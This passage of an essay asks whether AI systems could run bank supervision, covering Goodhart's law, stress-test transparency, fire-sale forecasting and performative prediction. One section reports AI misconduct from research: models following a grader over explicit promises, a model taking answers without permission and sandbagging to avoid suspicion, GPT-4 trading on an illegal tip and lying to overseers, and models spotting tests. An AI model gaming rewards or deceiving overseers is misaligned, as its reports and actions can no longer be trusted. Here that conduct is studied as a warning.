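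Partly correcting the mistake would not change the system's choice. If the authority raised B's weight to 90%, the bank would have to hold much more capital, but B would still have the lower weight and the system would still put everything into it. The choice would change only once B's weight passed 100%. A human lender with the same incentive might stop short of putting everything into B, out of habit or unease.

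### How a measure stops tracking its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose a supervisor compares many portfolios whose true tail losses vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, using a model whose errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, portfolios with measured losses 4 points below average have true losses only 2 points below average, on average. Choosing the best score partly selects for favourable errors, even if the model is right on average. A supervisor who knows roughly how large the errors are can correct for this by discounting extreme scores, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as probably the easiest kind to beat.

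In this example, improving the score still makes the portfolio safer, but by less than the score implies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that when very large gaps between a measure and its goal are common enough, pushing the measure further can stop helping or even do harm. This is a concern for bank regulation because risk models are most likely to be far off on the rare, very large losses that capital is meant to absorb.

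Extremal failures happen when someone pushes a measure outside the range in which it used to work. Most banks become safer if they hold more government-backed bonds, because they can sell bonds faster than loans. A system that learned this from ordinary banks and kept adding bonds could produce a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, where the main danger was a rise in interest rates. These failures are harder to anticipate, because the old relationship may hold well until shortly before it fails.

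In a causal failure, the regulator changes something that usually accompanies safety but doesn't produce it. Suppose cautious managers hold plenty of cash and also avoid reckless loans, so banks with a lot of cash rarely fail. If the regulator then requires every bank to hold that much cash, the reckless managers will comply and keep making the same loans.

Adversarial failures involve someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, in the years before 2008, capital rules rewarded banks for holding AAA securities, and issuers manufactured more AAA tranches.

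*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind is far from what Goodhart meant. The first objection matters for supervisors because a bank that legally buys a mispriced bond and a bank that falsifies its accounts would both count as adversarial, even though the first calls for a better rule and the second for an investigation. Two models from economics and computer science give a more precise account of how people respond to a measure.

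### Two models of how banks respond

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker doesn't mind a certain amount of work and cares only about the total hours, not how they are divided between the tasks. At a bank, the worker might be a risk department with 100 hours a week to divide between working on the figures that go into the regulatory model and looking for dangers that the model leaves out. If nothing depends on the figures, the department has no reason to neglect either task. If each hour spent on the figures saves the bank €10,000 in capital costs, and the other work brings no such reward, the department will spend all 100 hours on the figures.

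Holmström and Milgrom showed that if an employer needs both a measured and an unmeasured task done, the best bonus for the measured one can be zero, even when the measurement is perfect. This is an argument for capital requirements that respond only weakly to a bank's own estimates. The equivalent for a learning system is less clear. A person on a flat salary may do the unmeasured work anyway, out of professional pride, but a system trained from scratch learns nothing without a reward. An authority that starts from a general-purpose model has more options, because the model already contains much knowledge of what supervisors are for. Light training might preserve more of that knowledge than heavy training.

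The other model, strategic classification, dates from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The authority chooses and publishes a rule that sorts banks into pass and fail, knowing that each bank will then decide whether to pay to change its reported figures.

Suppose a bank needs a leverage ratio of 4% on the reporting date. Passing is worth €2m to it, and each temporary increase of 0.1 percentage points costs €1m, for example because the bank has to repay short-term borrowing for a day. It will pay for an increase of up to 0.2 points, so a bank whose ratio is usually 3.8% can pass. If the authority expects this, it can set the published minimum at 4.2%, and only banks whose ratio is usually at least 4% will find it worth passing. But a sound bank at 4.1% now has to pay for window dressing too.

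The authority also has to know what the manipulation costs. If one bank can get the same 0.1 points for €200,000, it can raise its reported ratio by a full point, and no single minimum will be right for both banks. The authority would do better to choose measures that are expensive to fake, such as the quarterly averages that Bassi and colleagues recommend. A bank that has to look stronger on every day of the quarter has little reason to fake the ratio instead of raising the capital the authority wanted.

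### When the system games its own objective

In both models, the banks do the gaming. But even when every bank is honest, a supervisor's system can satisfy its objective in an unintended way, such as avoiding failures by never declaring them. Economists call the relationship between a supervisor and a bank a principal-agent problem, because the supervisor relies on a bank whose aims and actions it can't fully observe. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that AI adds more of these problems, between the supervisor and its own system and between the bank and its system. They expect methods for managing the relationship between supervisor and bank to be inadequate for the new ones.

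The two kinds of gaming leave different evidence. Researchers found shading by comparing banks that gained from a low risk estimate with banks that didn't. A fault in the supervisor's system may distort every bank's result in the same way, in which case comparing banks would not reveal it. The supervisor would need an outside check, such as later losses or a full examination of some banks by people who had not seen the system's results.

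EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early days of AI, followed its objective too literally. It entered a naval wargame and defeated all its human competitors. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, it sank its own slowest ships to keep the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each victory, but it kept winning until they told Lenat that neither he nor the program was welcome. Lenat concluded that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes that hadn't been foreseen" rather than basic principles of fleet design.

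A system that has to raise the average capital ratio of banks can do so by closing the weakest ones. Suppose nine banks have a ratio of 12% and a tenth has 7%, for an average of 11.5%. Closing the tenth bank raises the average to 12% without making the other nine any safer. Closing a weak bank is sometimes the right decision, so a person who reviewed the order might not notice that the system would have recommended it whether or not it was right.

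### Evidence from current models

EURISKO's designers had not told it that sinking its own ships was wrong. Current models usually have a good idea of what people want from them, but training can still teach them to aim at something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different points in one training run. In that run, an automated grader scored the model's work, and the training reinforced whatever scored well.

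The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
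|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader rather than the leadership, and often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the disagreement was about trivial points of coding style, though its strength varied between tasks. They also found that in a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

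The experiments mostly involved coding, where graders are easy to anticipate, and safety training might have reduced the effect. They are still a serious warning for an authority that wants to train a system on its examiners' approval. The authority could use the same method to teach one copy of its system that reviewers favour leniency while the law demands strictness, teach another copy the reverse, and compare whether reviewers' preferences or the law's demands change the recommendations more.

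Training can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation with a fixed reward, traits correlated with high reward became more common, and those correlated with low reward became rarer. If examiners reward well-argued recommendations, and the best-argued ones in the training data happen to be lenient, the system may become more lenient as well as better at arguing.

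The usual way to correct a bad shortcut is to train on more varied cases, including some where the shortcut fails. That may not work for a system that aims at the grader's approval, because a system that predicts the grader correctly will score well in every case. Højmark and colleagues also argue that following the grader scores well in many settings, so they expect further training to make models rely on it more. More varied training might even increase this reliance, since narrower shortcuts would stop working.

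### Four remedies, tried on the two assets

Human feedback helps only if the people giving it know something that the score leaves out. Supervisors who see only that risk-weighted assets have fallen from 60 to 20 will approve the move into B, but those who also remember how B performed in the last crisis will reject it, and the system can learn from the rejection.

Feedback is good at preventing mistakes as crude as EURISKO's. When Danielsson and Uthemann asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships, it gave a sensible answer, though they suspected that the EURISKO story was in its training data. But o3 sometimes broke its promise even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. More feedback might teach such a system what its reviewers notice. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately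 submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Another remedy, championed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make the system uncertain about its objective. In the example, the system would treat B's risk weight as evidence of B's risk rather than as the truth. Suppose either the weight is right and B's tail loss is 1.6 (20% of A's), or the weight is wrong and B's tail loss is 10. If the system assigns equal probability to each, B's expected tail loss is 5.8. This is lower than A's 8, so the system still moves everything into B. It would choose A only if it assigned a probability above 76% to the weight being wrong.

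So uncertainty doesn't help much if the system only averages over it. A system that guarded against the worst case would choose A, but with thousands of assets it might refuse almost every loan. Consulting supervisors would work better here, because they can investigate how B performed in past recessions. Consulting them is less useful when the question is whether taxpayers or bondholders should bear a loss, because supervisors may have no authority to answer and the government may not have decided.

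Hard limits are more dependable but cruder. If the authority caps any one asset at 60, the system will hold exactly 60 of B. The tail loss will be 9.2, lower than 10 but higher than before the system started. A leverage minimum of 4% wouldn't stop the move either, though the bank would have to keep 4 of capital instead of 1.6. Limits are better at ruling out particular actions, such as issuing a capital order, if software enforces them. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip and lied to its overseers.

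Several objectives can work well, depending on how the authority combines them. Suppose it gets a second, independent estimate of tail loss that happens to be accurate. If the system minimises the sum of risk-weighted assets and tail loss, moving into B still looks excellent because it cuts the total from 69 to 30. If the system may reduce risk-weighted assets only when the second estimate doesn't rise, it has to stay at 50 of each. The second estimate therefore protects the bank only when it can block a change. But this kind of veto also blocks some good changes, and two estimates based on similar data may both be wrong about B.

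### Secret tests and the Federal Reserve

If banks and systems learn to satisfy a known test, an authority could keep the test secret or change it at random. The Federal Reserve's stress tests are the best evidence on how this works with banks. For years the Fed published the hypothetical recession but not the full details of the models it used to estimate each bank's losses in it.

The stress test results became predictable anyway. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. It also compared the two recession scenarios of 2014. Each set 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so one scenario could have been much harder on mortgages and the other on company loans. Yet for the average bank, the loss rates on different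 kinds of loans in one scenario explained 96% of the variation in the other. For Bank of America, the harsher scenario was in effect a stronger version of the other, with losses a little over 25% higher on each of the seven kinds of loan.

Stable portfolios and models would make results predictable even if no bank tried to game the test. But Glasserman and Tangirala note that banks have reasons to avoid investments that do badly in the tests and to align their own risk assessments with the Fed's. They found no significant link between a bank's projected losses and how its share price moved relative to the market when the results came out, which suggests that investors learned little. Real crises don't become easier to predict in this way, so a bank can get better at passing the test without getting better at surviving a crisis. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using more varied scenarios.

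The Fed has since moved towards openness. Business groups sued it, arguing that the secrecy of its framework broke the law on how agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models and inviting comments on them. Under the proposed timetable, it would publish each year's scenarios for comment by 15 October and finalise them by 15 February, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

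Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate and put on temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, the test itself could create a new risk to the system. Barr also expected banks to spend less on their own risk management and more on the Fed's models, the problem Holmström and Milgrom described.

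Barr argued that public comments could make the test too easy even if nobody games it. Suppose ten of a model's assumptions are wrong, five too harsh and five too lenient, and the errors cancel out. Banks will object to the five harsh ones and keep quiet about the rest. If the Fed corrects every mistake the banks point out, the test will be too easy, even though each correction was justified. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115bn. According to the proposal, changes to another model, of banks' income, would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would rely partly on the banking industry's own estimates.

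There is also a good case for publishing. A secret model can contain mistakes that nobody outside the authority can find, and a bank can't properly challenge a requirement without knowing how the authority calculated it. Glasserman and Tangirala's results also suggest that the Fed lost less by publishing than Barr feared, because secrecy had not kept the results unpredictable. But banks that can predict a total from past results still know less than banks that can read the formula and look for the asset it treats most favorably. As Barr pointed out, the Fed can't make the details secret again if publishing them turns out badly.

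The Fed left banks' stress-based requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, took this as a sign that the tests were already stagnating. In the June 2026 test, all 32 banks stayed above their minimums, and their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that this was the smallest fall since a reform of the tests in 2020. The result is not evidence of gaming, because the Fed attributes the small fall to higher interest income, and the banks may simply have been stronger.

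The board adopted the final rules on 30 September, again by 6–1. Every year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on important model changes, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements, with little effect on their overall level. On 3 December the banking groups told the court that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

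One of the new rules makes gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss, so a bank that hedges against only one gains little. An authority could go further and publish its models and a list of ten scenarios, then draw one at random after the reporting date. Banks could check the method but would not know which risk to hide. If every bank faced the same draw, none could complain of unequal treatment. But the random draw would make requirements jump from year to year, which the Fed has just tried to prevent. The authority could avoid the jumps by running all ten scenarios and using the worst result for each bank, though banks could then prepare for all ten.

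Secret tests of the supervisor's own system may also fail because the model may detect that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a supposed grader preference as a trap and sided with the users or the leadership instead. An authority therefore needs tests that look like ordinary cases. It should also keep some test results out of training, because a system that learns from every audit will eventually learn to pass audits.

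### Human supervisors have vague aims too

Supporters of delegation can reply that nobody has written down a precise objective for human supervisors either, so requiring one would disqualify them too. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people struggle with the same scarce data and shifting goals, and they call humans experts in reward hacking. The savings regulators who waited in the 1980s are an example.

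This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks vague aims alone rule out delegation. But people have ways of coping with vague aims. A human admiral who ordered the slowest ships sunk would probably face objections from junior officers. In a severe banking crisis, as Danielsson and Uthemann describe it, ministers, central bankers, judges and bankers with different training, ethics and aims arrive at an objective by arguing with each other. In the process they reveal information they had kept to themselves and sometimes abandon a goal. An authority could imitate part of this by having several systems with different objectives criticise each other's recommendations, but several systems would have no more right than one to decide who should lose money.

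Writing an objective down also makes the regulator accountable for it, an advantage that critics of delegation tend to overlook. An authority that had to choose between 20% and 43% of GDP as the cost of a crisis would have to defend its choice in public, whereas a committee of supervisors can act on either figure without stating it. Politicians may not welcome that accountability, since they sometimes settle on a vague aim because they disagree about what it should mean.

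The difficulty also varies with the task. An authority can reward a system for predicting which borrowers will default, because later defaults will show how good the predictions were, at least until banks change their lending in response. It can't check in the same way whether a country was right to give up 0.3% of its output every year for fewer crises.

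## Can a system trained on past data guide policy in a crisis?

Even after an authority has settled on an objective, it must know which action would achieve it in a crisis. A learning system gets most of that knowledge from past data. Sceptics object that the data contain very few crises, that the next one will be different, and that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

### Too few crises to learn from

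If a country has a crisis one year in 43, there is about a 39% chance that 40 years of its data contain none. Pooling data from 38 such countries would give about 35 crises. But many of these would be the same crisis, since the one that began in 2007 hit much of the rich world at once.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that all crises have the same broad causes. Financial institutions borrow heavily, rush into the safest assets when frightened, and can't tell which other institutions are in trouble. These weaknesses are always present to some degree, so an authority that knows about them still doesn't know where to look. In 2008 the crucial detail was which layers of repackaged subprime mortgages the banks had kept, and the authorities learned only afterwards that they had needed data on this.

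Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that severe crises are surprises almost by definition, because an authority that saw one coming would have prevented it. If so, a system trained on past crises learns mostly about dangers that authorities now watch for. The argument is slightly overstated, because authorities sometimes see a problem and fail to act in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

False alarms are a problem here too. If a system predicted 90% of crises but also gave a warning in 10% of calm years, fewer than one warning in five would be right. A government that restricted lending after each one would soon start to ignore the warnings.

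### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas pointed out that people adjust to the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This is a problem for any system trained on past data. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. For years unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed to have a choice between the two. But the relationship depended partly on people not expecting the inflation. Once governments accepted higher inflation, workers and companies came to expect it, and unemployment didn't stay low.

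The same could happen to a forecast of a fire sale. Suppose investment funds hold €100bn of corporate bonds, and past data show that they sell a tenth of them in a market crash. A central bank might prepare to buy €10bn. If the funds find out, they may keep less cash and hold €150bn of bonds, and then have to sell a fifth of them in the next crash. The central bank would face €30bn of sales, although its forecast was right for how the funds used to behave.

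Past data also contain the effects of past policy. In *Evidence-based supervision* (Buch, 2025), the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board pointed out that loan losses did not rise in the recessions caused by the pandemic and the energy crisis, partly because governments and central banks provided so much support. A model fitted to those years could learn that deep recessions barely harm banks. It would then badly underestimate loan losses in a recession in which the government couldn't afford to help.

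### Risk from inside the system

In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the financial system, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. They argue that endogenous risk does the most damage.

London's Millennium Bridge illustrates the problem. When it opened in 2000, it swayed slightly, and people adjusted their steps to keep their balance. This brought them into step, which made the bridge sway more. Anyone who assumed that pedestrians walk independently would have thought it almost impossible for so many to end up in step, and data on how people walk on solid ground would not have corrected the mistake.

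One of Danielsson and Shin's financial examples is the stock market crash of 1987. Many investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall in order to limit losses. It can work for one investor, but when many use it, their sales push prices down and trigger more sales. American shares fell by more than 20% in a day. (Banks that all use similar AI could react together in much the same way.)

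Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be excellent at measuring exogenous risk, and they think this is usually enough for supervising a single bank. It is not enough in a systemic crisis, because the behaviour that matters most appears only under extreme stress.

### Risk models disagree most in a crisis

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, measured how far standard risk models disagree. They used six common methods to forecast the 99% value-at-risk of each share in a sample of large American financial companies from 1970 to 2012. They divided each day's highest forecast by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 would mean that all the methods agreed.

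| | Highest forecast ÷ lowest forecast |
|---|---|
| Average over all shares and days | 2.26 |
| Worst day for the median company | 7.62 |
| Most extreme case | 71.43 |

The ratio was much higher in crises. On the median company's worst day, one method might have required €10m of capital and another €76m, with no obvious way to tell beforehand which was better. The ratio roughly tripled when the researchers tried the expected shortfall method the Basel Committee was then proposing, mostly because of how it sampled past data.

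Some of the models may have been right even though they disagreed, but their agreement the year before does little to help a supervisor choose one in the middle of a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues suspect that the models do badly because crises are rare and because all six treat risk as exogenous. The models also use only past prices, so the study is weaker evidence against a system that has data on who owns which assets.

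Tools that rely on past data may become less useful just when supervisors most need to look ahead, a problem Buch calls the "risk assessment paradox". Buch proposes running several kinds of analysis, comparing the results and applying judgement. In the EU's 2025 stress test, for example, banks lost less capital than in the 2023 test, but only because higher profits made up for larger losses.

The ECB also planned a reverse stress test for 2026. It would ask each bank to find a geopolitical scenario that costs it a set amount of capital, instead of giving every bank the same scenario. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is, and it doesn't have to resemble anything in the past. But the test depends on banks being willing to imagine their own worst case.

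### A fire sale in three periods

Economists have argued about forecasting without theory since at least 1947, when Tjalling Koopmans criticised studies of business cycles as "measurement without theory". Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, partly defend such forecasting. They find that a model that predicts fire sales well but can't predict the effects of an intervention can still help a regulator, provided the regulator knows something about those effects from other sources.

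Their theory has three periods. In the first, banks and other institutions choose which assets to hold. In the second, they have to raise cash, so they sell some assets early to buyers who can make less use of them, and the price falls as more assets are sold. In the third, the remaining assets pay out. Each institution ignores how its own sales lower the price everyone else gets.

The regulator can tax the sale of an asset in the second period and return the revenue to the institutions as a lump sum, so the tax changes what they sell without taking money from them overall. The regulator has to set the tax before the sales happen, without knowing how large they will be. A predictive model can provide some information about their size.

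### The best tax on one asset

Suppose banks in trouble would sell L₀ = 100 million bonds if there were no tax. Every million bonds sold lowers the price by g = €0.10, so the price falls by €10. Each €1 of tax per bond reduces sales by b = 5 million, because banks find some of the cash in other, more expensive ways. With a tax of t, sales are

L = L₀ − b × t

If the regulator raises the tax slightly, sales fall by b for each euro of the increase. The price rises by b × g, and the banks gain this on each of the L bonds they still sell. The benefit is therefore b × g × L.

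The tax also has costs. A bank facing a tax of t will pay up to t more per bond to find cash elsewhere, so holding back another b bonds costs b × t. Clayton and Coppola add a cost for the regulator's imperfect tools, which here comes to c × t for each extra euro of tax. The regulator should raise the tax until the benefit equals the cost:

b × g × L = (b + c) × t

Replacing L with L₀ − b × t gives

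t = (b × g × L₀) / (b + b² × g + c)

If c is 2.5, the best tax is 50/10, or €5 per bond. Sales fall to 75 million and the price falls by €7.50 instead of €10.

The formula's numerator multiplies b × g, the causal effect of the tax on the price, by L₀, which measures the social benefit of a better price because banks gain more from it when they have to sell more bonds. If the tax can't move the price, even a correct forecast of an enormous fire sale is no reason to impose the tax. Clayton and Coppola's rule for many assets has the same form.

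The formula counts the banks' gains but not the losses of the buyers, who pay more. If the regulator cared equally about banks and buyers, the best tax in this example would be zero, since the higher price only moves money from buyers to banks. Clayton and Coppola justify their choice by pointing out that if the buyers are short of money early on and can't borrow, banks could compensate them in advance and leave everyone better off. A regulator might also favour banks because their failures spread.

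### What a forecast is worth

Now suppose the regulator knows b, g and c, but sales without a tax are equally likely to be 20 million or 180 million bonds. Without a forecast, it should act as if sales would be the average, 100 million.

| | Tax per bond | Average gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | €5 every time | €125m |
| Perfect forecast | €1 or €9 | €205m |

Prediction can help even when the regulator learns nothing new about how the tax works. The forecast adds €80m because the regulator now uses a high tax in the big fire sale and a low one in the small sale, while the average tax stays at €5.

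Forecasting helps much less where intervention has little effect. If each €1 of tax reduced sales by only 0.5 million bonds, a perfect forecast would add about €2.6m instead of €80m. Clayton and Coppola conclude that regulators should focus their forecasting on markets where they already expect their interventions to have a strong effect.

The example also shows how a good forecast can do harm. Suppose the regulator believes that b is 5 when it is 0.5. Without a forecast, its €5 tax leaves the banks an average of €13m worse off than if it had done nothing, including the cost of the regulator's imperfect tools. With a perfect forecast, the average loss grows to €21m, because the regulator now applies its largest tax in the largest fire sale. Clayton and Coppola assume that the regulator starts with sound beliefs about its tools, so this doesn't happen in their theory. A sceptic could fairly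 ask where those beliefs would come from, given how few crises there have been.

### Caution and moral hazard

Clayton and Coppola also allow institutions to anticipate the regulator. Suppose a bank buys a bond knowing that it may have to sell it in a fire sale. With no intervention, it would lose €10. With the €5 tax, it would lose €12.50, of which €7.50 is the loss on the price and €5 is the tax. The lump sum doesn't depend on what this bank sells, so the bank has a reason to hold fewer of these bonds.

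A hedge fund outside the regulator's reach wouldn't pay the tax, so it would lose only €7.50 instead of €10, which gives it a reason to hold more of the bonds. This is moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else reduces their losses. Whether the tax makes the system safer in the long run therefore depends partly on who holds the bonds.

In a real crisis, authorities are more likely to offer support than to impose a tax. Paying banks €5 for each bond they keep would reduce sales just as much, but it would also give banks more incentive to buy the bonds beforehand. Clayton and Coppola show that a purely predictive model doesn't strengthen this incentive, because the average payment is the same with or without the forecast. A model that gave the regulator more information about the payments' effects could strengthen it, since the regulator might then change the average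 payment.

In SIEPR's *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, a summary from a Stanford research institute, Coppola says that investors may also respond by shifting risk to a part of the system "more invisible to the regulator". In the theory, the regulator can discourage this with an advance tax on holding assets that are hard to assess, but few real regulators have that power over every kind of investor.

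This partly answers Lucas's critique, because institutions in the theory change their portfolios when they expect a different policy. But the theory assumes that the regulator understands its tools, and sceptics doubt that past data can provide that understanding.

### Predicting trades in the 2020 crash

Clayton and Coppola also built a learning system to test whether such forecasts were possible. For the 2025 draft, they used quarterly records of institutional investors' holdings from the data company FactSet, starting in 2005. They arranged these as a graph that links each investor to the assets it holds. The system describes each investor by its assets and each asset by the investors that hold it. It repeats this three times, so that its description of a fund also reflects other funds with similar holdings.

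They trained it to fill in holdings that they had hidden and to predict how each investor would change each holding in the next quarter. They didn't train it to predict fire sales, because it might have memorised the details of a few past ones. This is a good way to deal with the shortage of crises to learn from, as long as funds' behaviour in a crisis has something in common with their trading in ordinary quarters.

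To test this, researchers trained a system only on data through the third quarter of 2019, then had it predict trades during the 2020 crash.

| Task (2025 draft) | Correlation with the truth, outside the training data |
|---|---|
| Filling in hidden holdings | above 0.90 |
| Predicting trades | just under 0.30 |

The trade forecasts were about as good in periods of market stress, including 2020, as in calm ones. They were also about as good for actively managed funds, so the system wasn't just predicting the mechanical trades of index funds. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.30 with actual trades, which means they account for only about 9% of the variation. A regulator could still use them to decide which funds to look at first.

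Another problem is that the best tax in the theory depends on total sales, which the system does not forecast. Clayton and Coppola subtracted the average change in holdings of each asset, so the system predicts which investors will sell more of a bond than other holders do. If every fund sold a fifth of its holding, this measure would show nothing unusual.

The panic of March 2020 lasted weeks, and the Federal Reserve announced support for corporate bonds before the quarter ended. The data therefore show how funds traded in a crash with a rescue, which might be a poor guide to how they would trade in a crash without one.

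The later version, *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026), covers non-bank institutions with nearly $40 trillion of wealth. Its system explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns across assets during stress events as traditional approaches did. This is closer to what a regulator needs, because returns partly reflect total sales. How useful the improvement is depends on how much the older approaches explained, since ten times 1% is only 10%. The system also gave informative forecasts for whole classes of assets that Clayton and Coppola had left out of its training, which is evidence that past data can help even with a new kind of asset.

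Neither version tested an intervention. No regulator taxed or bought anything because of the forecasts, so the investors had no reason to change their behaviour to avoid or exploit such measures. The results show that some patterns last into a crisis, but not that they would last once a regulator started acting on them. Coppola says the approach still "needs a lot more R&D".

### Warnings that change what they predict

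A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, if only by making people worry. Computer scientists call such predictions performative. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong.

Suppose a system forecasts what percentage of a group of weak banks will fail. In one country only supervisors see the forecast, and they work harder when it is high:

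failures = 24 − 0.5 × forecast

In another country the forecast is public, and depositors withdraw their money when it is high:

failures = 2 + 0.9 × forecast

Each authority first forecasts the failures that would occur if nobody reacted. It then changes the forecast every year to match the previous year's result.

| | Private: forecast | Private: failures | Public: forecast | Public: failures |
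|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 24% | 12% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Year 2 | 12% | 18% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Year 3 | 18% | 15% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Eventually | 16% | 16% | 20% | 20% |

Both forecasts eventually became perfectly accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such forecasts stable because they best predict the outcomes they help produce. But the private forecast did the most good in the first year, when it was double the actual failure rate of 12%. The public forecast became accurate by causing most of the failures it predicted. Without it, only 2% of the banks would have failed.

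An authority that only compared forecasts with outcomes would be satisfied in both countries. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the truth. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that seek a stable prediction arrive at the worst one available.

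*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is about measures that become less reliable when someone uses them for control, but the public forecast became more reliable.

An earlier paper in financial economics, *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013), similarly describes risk in equilibrium as the point where perceived and actual risk match, because people who expect trouble act in ways that bring it about. The public forecast of 20% is such a point. To find a better one, the authority would have to know how depositors respond to forecasts. That is a causal effect, like that of the tax in Clayton and Coppola's theory, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't reveal it.

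### Setting capital when the error is unknown

Capital rules depend on knowing how wrong a forecast might be. In *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2024) argues that this is often impossible with AI models. An insurer in the EU must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If an AI model estimates the chance of a destructive earthquake in Tokyo, nobody can say with mathematical rigour how far off the estimate might be. This is true even if the model produces a range around its estimate, because the range is also a prediction.

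Ordinary loans pose a different difficulty, because no single loan can make the bank fail. Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default. If defaults are independent, the bank should expect between about 940 and 1,060 of them in 95% of years. This range accounts only for chance variation, not for error in the model. If the model is biased and the true chance is 1.3%, there will be about 1,300 defaults, well above the range.

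A regulator could require an extra buffer of capital, but Wang points out that the regulator wouldn't know how large to make it. In the earlier example of €100m of company lending, raising the probability of default from 1% to 2% added €1.8m to the capital requirement. If the model might be wrong by that much, the right buffer could be anywhere from nothing to €1.8m. A very large buffer would be safe but would remove much of the benefit of a more accurate model.

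Wang accepts that AI may well make banks safer, but argues that the present rules have no way to measure this. In Toronto Centre's *Artificial Intelligence and Prudential Supervision* (2025), a podcast for supervisors, Wang adds that capital rules rely on frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a long-run frequency. Most proposed ways to measure AI models' uncertainty are Bayesian, and treat probability as a degree of belief. Regulators would have to approve particular measures or rethink the basis of the rules, though Wang thought they could perhaps wait while few firms used such models.

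Much of this problem is older than AI. The 99.9% target in the Basel formula also holds only if the formula's assumptions are correct, and the models that disagreed by a factor of more than seven were all conventional. Methods such as conformal prediction use a model's past errors to put a reliable range around its predictions, however complicated the model is. These methods generally require new cases to resemble old ones, so they are least dependable in a crisis.

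Supervisors could use disagreement between several models as a rough guide to how wrong the models might be. A buffer that grew with the disagreement would be procyclical, so supervisors would do better to set it in good times, using the widest disagreement in past crises. They would still have to use judgement to decide its size.

### A trial of forecasts and interventions

An authority could test some of the facts in dispute, starting with sealed forecasts. Each quarter the system would predict total sales of each asset, and the authority would file the predictions without publishing or acting on them. Later it would compare them with its own economists' forecasts and with simple measures such as leverage. It wouldn't have to wait 43 years for a result, because smaller panics, like the one in British government bonds in 2022, are more common. Forty countries running this test could also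 expect about one systemic crisis a year among them, though most would come in clusters.

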